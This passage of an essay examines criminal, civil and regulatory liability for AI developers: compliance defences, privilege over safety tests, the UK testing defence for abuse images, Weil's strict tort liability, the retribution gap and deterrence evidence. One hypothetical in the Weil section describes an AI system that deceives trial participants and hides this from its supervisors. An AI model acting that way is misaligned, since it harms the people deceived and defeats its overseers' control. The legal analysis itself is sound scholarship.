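Arlen opposes a complete defence for companies with good compliance programmes, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *NYU Law Professor Jennifer Arlen on Corporate Crime and Prosecutorial Discretion*. *Deterring Corporate Crime* (2022) argues that countries should not exempt a company from liability solely because its programme appears effective. This is a serious objection to Slabe's offence, because a developer could have an impressive set of tests, discover a dangerous incident and tell nobody, yet still persuade a jury that its precautions had been reasonable. A legislature could address this by making prompt reporting a condition of the defence.

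The model simplifies developers' motives. Many would test without any threat of prosecution, because customers, regulators and their own staff expect it. Testing a chatbot also makes it safer only if somebody acts on the results, whereas a broker may behave better just from knowing that someone is listening.

### Records and legal privilege

Test results can help convict a company only if prosecutors can get them. Arlen and Kraakman note that American companies can't use the constitutional right against self-incrimination to withhold their records. When prosecutors investigated the investment firm Princeton Newport in the 1980s, they used its documents and taped calls as evidence. Florida's published subpoena to OpenAI didn't list test results, but a later subpoena could.

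Some companies may hope to protect their tests from disclosure by involving lawyers. In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the US Supreme Court held that privilege can protect what employees tell a company's lawyers so that the company can get legal advice, but not the underlying facts. England's privilege for legal advice is narrower and covers only employees authorised to obtain that advice for the company. An investigation that lawyers run after a death may well be privileged, but routine tests that engineers run to improve a product generally aren't, even if the engineers copy a lawyer into the email.

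Privilege is also of little use to a company that wants to prove it had reasonable procedures, because it can't ask jurors to acquit it based on its thorough testing while refusing to let them see the tests.

Legislators could create a legal privilege that keeps safety test results secret. By the end of 1996, at least 18 American states had created similar privileges for companies' audits of their compliance with environmental law. Arlen and Kraakman concluded that these privileges did not give companies adequate incentives to monitor, investigate and report, and the example shows one reason why. With the privilege, testing would no longer raise the chance of conviction under attribution, and expected fines would fall from £2 million to £1.2 million. But that £800,000 saving would not justify spending £3 million on tests. The privilege would also deprive prosecutors of good evidence against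 companies that ignored their test results.

Deleting records is riskier than never creating them. A company may routinely delete old files if no law requires it to keep them, but destroying them to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison. A company is better protected if it records the reasons for a decision along with the test result. A note containing only "0.3% failure rate, launch approved" proves that someone knew of the danger. Including the alternatives the company considered and its reasons for judging the remaining risk acceptable may help to show that taking the risk was justified.

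### Testing for child abuse images

A developer may commit a crime by testing whether its model's safeguards block child abuse images. The tester would ask the model for such an image, and if the safeguards fail, the tester has deliberately made an illegal image. Good motives are not a general defence. Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, told the opposition that companies were "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" when testing for these images. Developers therefore could not find out when their safeguards failed or whether a repair had worked.

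Testers can partly avoid the problem by checking separately whether a model will produce sexual images and whether it will produce images of children. If it does both, it might also combine them, but testers can't measure how often. Fake intimate images of adults are easier to test for, because a consenting adult can supply the photographs.

Sections 111 and 112 of the Crime and Policing Act let ministers make regulations that give authorised testers a defence. The defence can cover making and possessing child abuse images, possessing image generators, and offences concerning extreme pornography and intimate images. Ministers can attach conditions to an authorisation, charge fees for it and withdraw it, and the regulations can make it a crime to break the conditions. According to Parallel Parliament, the minister promised in the Lords debate of 27 November 2025 that the conditions would be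 rigorous. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers. It also reports that the foundation received 426 reports of AI-generated abuse material, up from 199 a year earlier.

These sections came into force on 29 June 2026, but they protect no one until ministers make the regulations, which both Houses of Parliament must approve in draft, and then authorise particular testers. A developer who starts testing before then is still at risk.

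The sections also don't require anyone to test. Briefly's *UK seeks to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*, a digest of a BBC report, quotes a call for "a mandatory duty for AI developers to use this provision". If testing is voluntary, the developers who most need it may be the least likely to apply. But requiring every developer to test would greatly increase the number of people who handle illegal images, and small companies may lack the secure systems and psychological support the work requires. Parliament could instead require developers to have an authorised specialist test their models.

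The four rules would treat this gap in testing differently. Under strict liability, a company could be guilty of producing an image that it had no lawful way to test for. Under a failure-to-prevent offence, a jury could hardly blame it for not running tests that were themselves illegal. Once authorisation to test is available, though, prosecutors could ask why a large developer of image models never applied for it. The failure-to-prevent offence might therefore make testing compulsory in practice, even though the Act makes it optional.

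The defence doesn't cover tests for other unlawful outputs. Someone who tests whether a chatbot will give terrorist instructions may collect information useful to terrorists, which is an offence in the UK unless they have a reasonable excuse. Genuine safety testing is probably a reasonable excuse, but the tester would have to rely on prosecutors and courts to agree.

### Which practice would have changed the verdict in the launch case

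Under attribution through an employee, the launch company is not guilty, because no single employee both knew of the risk and took it. If the senior vice-president had read a summary that included the 0.3% failure rate and the missing filter, and had then delayed the launch, there would have been no crime to attribute. If the senior vice-president had launched anyway, the company might have been guilty of reckless homicide in some American states.

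If the assistant's conduct counted as the company's own, acting faster on the flagged account would have been the most promising change. If the reviewer had suspended the account before the fatal conversation, the assistant could not have knowingly helped that user, unless he had opened another one. Sharing the test results would have mattered only if someone had used them to change the assistant's answer.

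Under aggregation, the company is guilty of the invented crime of knowingly releasing an assistant that sometimes gives tactical advice and has no working filter. It could have avoided conviction by waiting for the filter, but not by telling the senior vice-president about the problem, because the company already counted as knowing. It would also have avoided conviction if it had never run the test, since no employee would then have known that the assistant gave such advice.

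Under Slabe's offence, skipping the test would probably have made a conviction more likely. Finishing the filter before launch would have been the best single change, but a jury might still have asked why nobody acted on the flagged account. The company would have had a much stronger defence if it had also included the test results in the summary and set a deadline for reviewing flagged accounts.

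If producing the advice were an offence with no defence, the company could have avoided conviction only by preventing that particular answer. A filter that blocked 90% of harmful answers would have given it a 90% chance of doing so. Under Kidron's version, the company could have avoided conviction even if the filter had missed that answer, as long as it had finished the filter and met the other conditions of the reasonable steps defence.

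## Whether criminal conviction adds anything to damages and regulatory fines

A developer might finish its filters and read its test results just as carefully to avoid a lawsuit or a regulator's fine as to avoid a conviction. One participant in the discussion of *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* therefore asked what criminal liability would add, since most defendants would be companies, which can't go to prison. Slabe answers that damages "only move money between two parties" and say nothing about whether the conduct was wrong. The full argument has three premises and a conclusion:

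1. Some unlawful outputs are public wrongs.
2. Damages leave the wrong unnamed, and a court awards them only if a victim sues.
3. A conviction condemns the wrong and lets a court make orders that it could not make in a claim for damages.
4. Civil law is therefore not enough.

### Testing the premises

A public wrong is one that the whole community has reason to condemn, so the state can prosecute a burglar even if the householder forgives him. A death threat from a person is clearly a public wrong, but one from a chatbot is closer to an accident if nobody was at fault, even though it may frighten its reader just as much. The first premise is therefore doubtful for outputs themselves. It is more convincing for some of the decisions behind them, such as launching an assistant without its filter when the company's own tests show that it sometimes advises attackers. A conviction for that decision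 would condemn a careless launch, which is a lesser wrong than helping a murderer.

The second premise, that damages depend on victims, is correct. Hugging Face did not sue OpenAI over the July 2026 intrusion, and Slabe thinks this was rational for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry. A victim also has to know whom to sue. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, cites a Reuters report that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible, and Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by then. If a model produces an abuse image that shows no real child, there may be nobody who can sue.

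But legislators can reduce this dependence without creating a crime. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the dangers of AI, would allow class actions and let attorneys general seek civil penalties. It would also stop developers from using contracts to force claims into private arbitration.

Damages cases can also identify the wrong. A court that finds a company negligent declares that it failed to take reasonable care, and punitive damages are openly meant to punish. Most civil claims settle before a court makes any such finding, but many prosecutions also end in settlements. Shirley (2023), in *Crime and Punishment*, counted an average of five guilty pleas a year by US public companies between 2001 and 2018, compared with seven agreements that let the company avoid conviction. These agreements usually come with a published statement of what the company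 did, unlike most civil settlements, but they do not produce the conviction that was supposed to justify using criminal law.

The third premise is weaker than it looks. Slabe mentions orders to withdraw a model, withhold a capability or build a compliance programme under supervision, but regulators have already imposed similar measures without a conviction. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission reached a settlement that required Everalbum, a photo storage company, to delete face recognition models it had built from users' photographs. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and the company withdrew ChatGPT from Italy for about four weeks.

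The conclusion would not follow even if all three premises were true, because they compare conviction only with damages and ignore regulation. Conviction offers public condemnation after proof to a high standard, which neither damages nor regulation can fully match. The value of that condemnation depends on prosecutors seeking it only against companies that deserve it. Slabe makes this point against strict criminal liability, under which a court would condemn even a company that was ready to prove it had done everything right.

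### Weil's case for strict liability in tort

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, would put civil claims at the centre of AI policy. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) starts from a negative externality, in that developers profit from their systems while other people bear much of the risk. Making developers pay for the harm gives them a reason to reduce it. Without that incentive, regulators would have to write safety rules for a technology that developers understand better than they do.

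Ordinary negligence law does this badly because courts ask narrow questions. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the example of a driver who runs someone over in a large SUV. A court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the danger or whether the driver needed such a large car. Similarly, a court would ask whether a developer had run the usual tests, but probably not whether it should have released the model. Weil would apply the strict liability that already covers people who use dynamite or keep tigers. They pay for harm that results from the activity's danger, however careful they were.

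This answers one of the main objections to pure attribution in criminal law. Calling a careful company a criminal because its assistant helped a killer seems unfair, but making it compensate the victim's family seems much less so. Weil's rule would still require proof of causation, and the killer's free choice could be an obstacle to proving it.

Some harms are too large for any company to pay for. A company that would go bankrupt after killing a thousand people has no additional financial reason to avoid killing a million. Weil's solution is to charge for the risk of a catastrophe when a smaller accident reveals it. Suppose an AI system runs a clinical trial, deceives people into taking part, and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so compensation comes to $10 million. Jurors also find that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a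 catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is

$$0.002 \times \$1{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000 = \$2{,}000{,}000{,}000$$

and each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages as well as the $100,000.

Weil admits that current American law is an obstacle. Punitive damages generally require malice or recklessness, which few plaintiffs could prove in such a case. State courts or legislatures could change that rule, but they would have less freedom over the size of the award, which is 200 times the compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few awards of ten times the compensation or more would satisfy constitutional due process.

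The award also depends heavily on the probability of catastrophe, which nobody knows how to measure. If it were 0.02%, the punitive damages should be $200 million instead of $2 billion. Weil replies that regulators must make similar guesses, and that jurors would at least have seen how the system failed. That is fair, but a regulator can revise a safety rule as evidence improves, whereas the company has to pay a final verdict.

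The scheme also works only if there are enough small accidents. With 1,000 of these "warning shots" for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover a catastrophe 1,000 times larger than the most a company could pay after any one accident, but with ten they can cover one only ten times larger. Weil would therefore also require developers to buy insurance, with more cover for more dangerous models, so that an insurer examines each model before its release.

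Weil accepts that tort law doesn't work for harms nobody can sue over, such as election interference. The same limit applies to an abuse image of an imaginary child or a threat that never reaches its target. Punitive damages for catastrophic risk would do little about such outputs, because few of them suggest that a catastrophe was close.

### What a regulator can do

Ofcom can act against a service that breaches its duties under the Online Safety Act without having to identify a victim or prove a guilty mind. It can order the service to change its practices and fine it up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In serious cases it can ask a court to make payment companies or internet providers cut the service off. The fine goes to the state, so victims who want compensation still have to sue.

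| Route | Who brings the case | What they must prove | What they can obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence claim | A victim | That carelessness probably caused the harm | Compensation, sometimes punitive damages or an injunction |
| Weil's strict liability | A victim | That the system probably caused the harm | Compensation, and punitive damages for catastrophic risk |
| Online Safety Act | Ofcom | A breach of a safety duty | A fine, changes to the service, or a court order restricting it |
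| Prosecution | Usually the state | The offence, beyond reasonable doubt, apart from any defence the company must prove | A conviction, a fine, compensation for victims, and sometimes supervision |

For a large developer, the regulatory fine could easily be the most expensive item in the table, but it may be hard to collect. In October 2025 Ofcom fined 4chan, an American message board, £20,000 for not answering requests for information, and the board's lawyer said it would not pay.

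Canato (2025), in *Collective Risk Allocation and Restorative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, also prefers non-criminal strict liability for breaches of safety standards, because guilt is hard to prove when many people shape a system. Canato would combine it with restorative justice, in which those responsible for a harm meet the people affected and try to repair it. OpenAI's work with Hugging Face after the intrusion was a little like this, but the two companies arranged it between themselves without involving the public.

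### The retribution gap

People who suffer serious harm often want to see someone punished as well as to be compensated. Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, argues that people look for a culpable wrongdoer when harm occurs, but will find one less often as autonomous machines cause more of it. The machines can't deserve blame because they lack the necessary mental capacities. Their makers often won't deserve it either, or will deserve too little to match the harm, because they neither intended nor foresaw what the machine did. Danaher calls the result a "retribution gap", a public demand for punishment with no fitting target.

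Danaher relies on experiments by the psychologists Kevin Carlsmith and John Darley, who found that people match punishment to blame even when they say they favour deterrence. The retribution gap would be fairly small in the launch case, because the killer can be punished. It would be much larger if a chatbot had persuaded a suicidal user to end their life, since there might be no human criminal.

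Convicting the company to close the gap may satisfy nobody. Danaher notes that after the 2008 financial crisis the public wanted individual bankers punished, not just their banks fined. Conviction may also be unfair. If a company took every reasonable precaution, convicting it because people are angry makes it a scapegoat.

Another possibility is to hold senior managers responsible for their machines, as military commanders are for their troops. Danaher thinks that announcing such a rule in advance would make it fairer to punish the managers, but warns of the precedent of the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita. The United States executed him in 1946 for crimes his troops had committed in the Philippines, although his communications had broken down and he was allegedly unaware of them.

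Kraaijeveld (2019) replies in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* that wanting retribution doesn't justify seeking it. On this account, anger evolved because punishing people had useful effects, so feeling angry is poor evidence that punishment is right regardless of its effects. People should therefore try to control their anger when a machine causes harm and nobody is to blame, much as they should control an unconscious prejudice. The evolutionary argument would apply equally to anger at an ordinary murderer, which makes it broader than Kraaijeveld needs. A retributivist can reach the same conclusion about machines more simply, since retributivists already believe it is wrong to punish people who don't deserve it.

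Danaher still has a practical point that people may lose trust in courts or take matters into their own hands if courts never seem to hold anyone responsible. Kraaijeveld reports that after a self-driving Uber killed Elaine Herzberg, people near Phoenix threw rocks at self-driving vans and slashed their tyres. A public investigation that explained what went wrong might calm some of that anger without a conviction.

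### The sanctions and who bears them

A fine comes out of the company's money, so shareholders bear most of it, including those who bought their shares after the crime. Customers may pay some of it through higher prices. Fines are often smaller than the law allows. Haugh and McCartney (2024), in *DPA Discounts*, found that prosecutors consistently discounted the penalties in more than ten years of American settlements over foreign bribery. Kolaric, Flore and Schiereck (2017), in *Settlement agreement types of federal corporate prosecution in the U.S*, found that share prices tended to rise when companies settled criminal cases. Investors may have been relieved to know the amount, having already marked the shares down when they heard of the investigation.

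Restitution costs the shareholders in the same way, but the money goes to victims, who don't have to bring their own claim. It requires an identifiable victim with a measurable loss, so it would not help with most abuse images or threats.

Under a monitorship, an outside expert checks the company's conduct and reports to the prosecutors or the court. This puts more pressure on managers than a fine does because the monitor reviews their decisions. The reforms can also cost more than the penalty. Shirley reports that Walmart paid $137 million to settle a foreign bribery case in 2019 but estimated that it had spent more than $900 million on investigations and better compliance. At the launch company, a monitor could check that test results reached whoever approved the next launch. That is a sensible remedy for what went wrong, provided the monitor knows enough about AI to tell a good test from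 a bad one.

A court could also suspend some or all of a company's business, as Florida's attorney general has proposed. Employees and customers would then suffer along with shareholders. Opponents of corporate prosecution often cite the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after it was convicted in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later. But Shirley cites a study by Markoff that examined companies convicted between 2001 and 2010 and found that none went out of business as a result.

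Withdrawing a model is the sanction most specific to AI. In the forum discussion, one participant proposed banning a convicted model and its close relatives for a fixed period, then requiring the developer to retrain the model and prove it safe. The company would lose income in proportion to the model's popularity. Another participant objected that a hospital or a small software firm might have built a product on the model, and could lose that product because a stranger had provoked the model into a crime. The proposer replied only that this sounded like a good incentive for companies. It might encourage customers who can compare models to pick a safer one, but it would also harm those who had no way to discover the fault. A court could reduce the harm by giving customers time to switch, unless the danger was urgent. If people had already downloaded the model, a ban would be very difficult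 to enforce.

### Does punishing companies deter them?

*Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) is the most thorough review of the evidence. It covers 265 eligible studies and combines comparable results. Many of its estimates are correlations, where zero means no relationship and a positive number means that more punishment goes with less crime.

| What the studies examined, comparing companies | Number of estimates | Average correlation | 95% confidence interval |
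|---|---|---|---|
| Punitive sanctions | 10 | 0.083 | −0.02 to 0.18 |
| Regulatory policies, such as inspections | 18 | −0.061 | −0.18 to 0.06 |
| Several kinds of measure together | 6 | 0.114 | 0.01 to 0.22 |

Only the combined measures had a statistically significant effect, and that correlation would account for only about 1% of the variation in offending. The results for regulation depended on the type of study. Eight studies that compared groups of companies found a large deterrent effect (0.87 standard deviations), while the 18 correlations in the table linked regulation to slightly more offending.

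These figures don't show that punishment fails. Most of the studies compared companies at a single point in time, and companies that offend more also attract more punishment, which can hide a deterrent effect. But studies with weaker designs tended to find more deterrence. The review also counted civil and administrative breaches as corporate crime, so it can't isolate the effect of a criminal conviction. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), a later analysis, also favoured combining measures and linked this to "responsive regulation", in which officials start with persuasion and turn to harsher sanctions if it fails. Under that approach, prosecution is useful mainly as a threat that regulators can fall back on.

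Shirley's study comes closer to isolating the effect of conviction. It compared how US public companies' conduct changed after 212 settlements, some involving a guilty plea and others an agreement that avoided one. Companies that avoided conviction were less likely to face another federal prosecution, while those that pleaded guilty showed no similar improvement. But the companies that avoided conviction went on to commit more regulatory violations. Prosecutors don't choose at random which companies to convict, so these associations may reflect differences between the companies.

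Monitors may explain part of the pattern. *Out of Site, Out of Mind?* (Gallo, Lynch and Tomy, 2023) studied companies under government-appointed monitors. According to Shirley's summary, violations fell while the monitor was there and rose afterwards. Supervision seems to work while it lasts, but not to produce the lasting change of culture that prosecutors hope for.

Better evidence will be hard to get. Lund and Sarin note in *Corporate Crime and Punishment* that the US government does not measure corporate crime rates as it does for most other crimes. Companies also rarely face criminal sanctions, and Kluin, Schell-Busey and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding Corporate Criminal Careers* that nobody knows how civil, regulatory and criminal cases together affect corporate offending.

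These findings apply only loosely to AI developers. The studies mostly concern breaches such as bribery, false accounting and pollution, which managers can often order staff to stop. Managers cannot eliminate a chatbot's errors by order, so a threat of punishment would have to influence decisions about testing, filters and launch dates. A few executives make those decisions and can see the risks in advance, which may make them easier to deter than a salesman paying a bribe abroad. But developers are also competing to release products quickly, and a fine several years away may matter less to them than a launch next month.

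Delay is a particular problem for criminal law. The Serious Fraud Office investigated Ultra Electronics for eight years, and developers often replace their models within a year. By the time a court could order a convicted company to withdraw a dangerous model, the company would probably have retired it already. A regulator, or a civil court granting an injunction, could act while people were still using the model.
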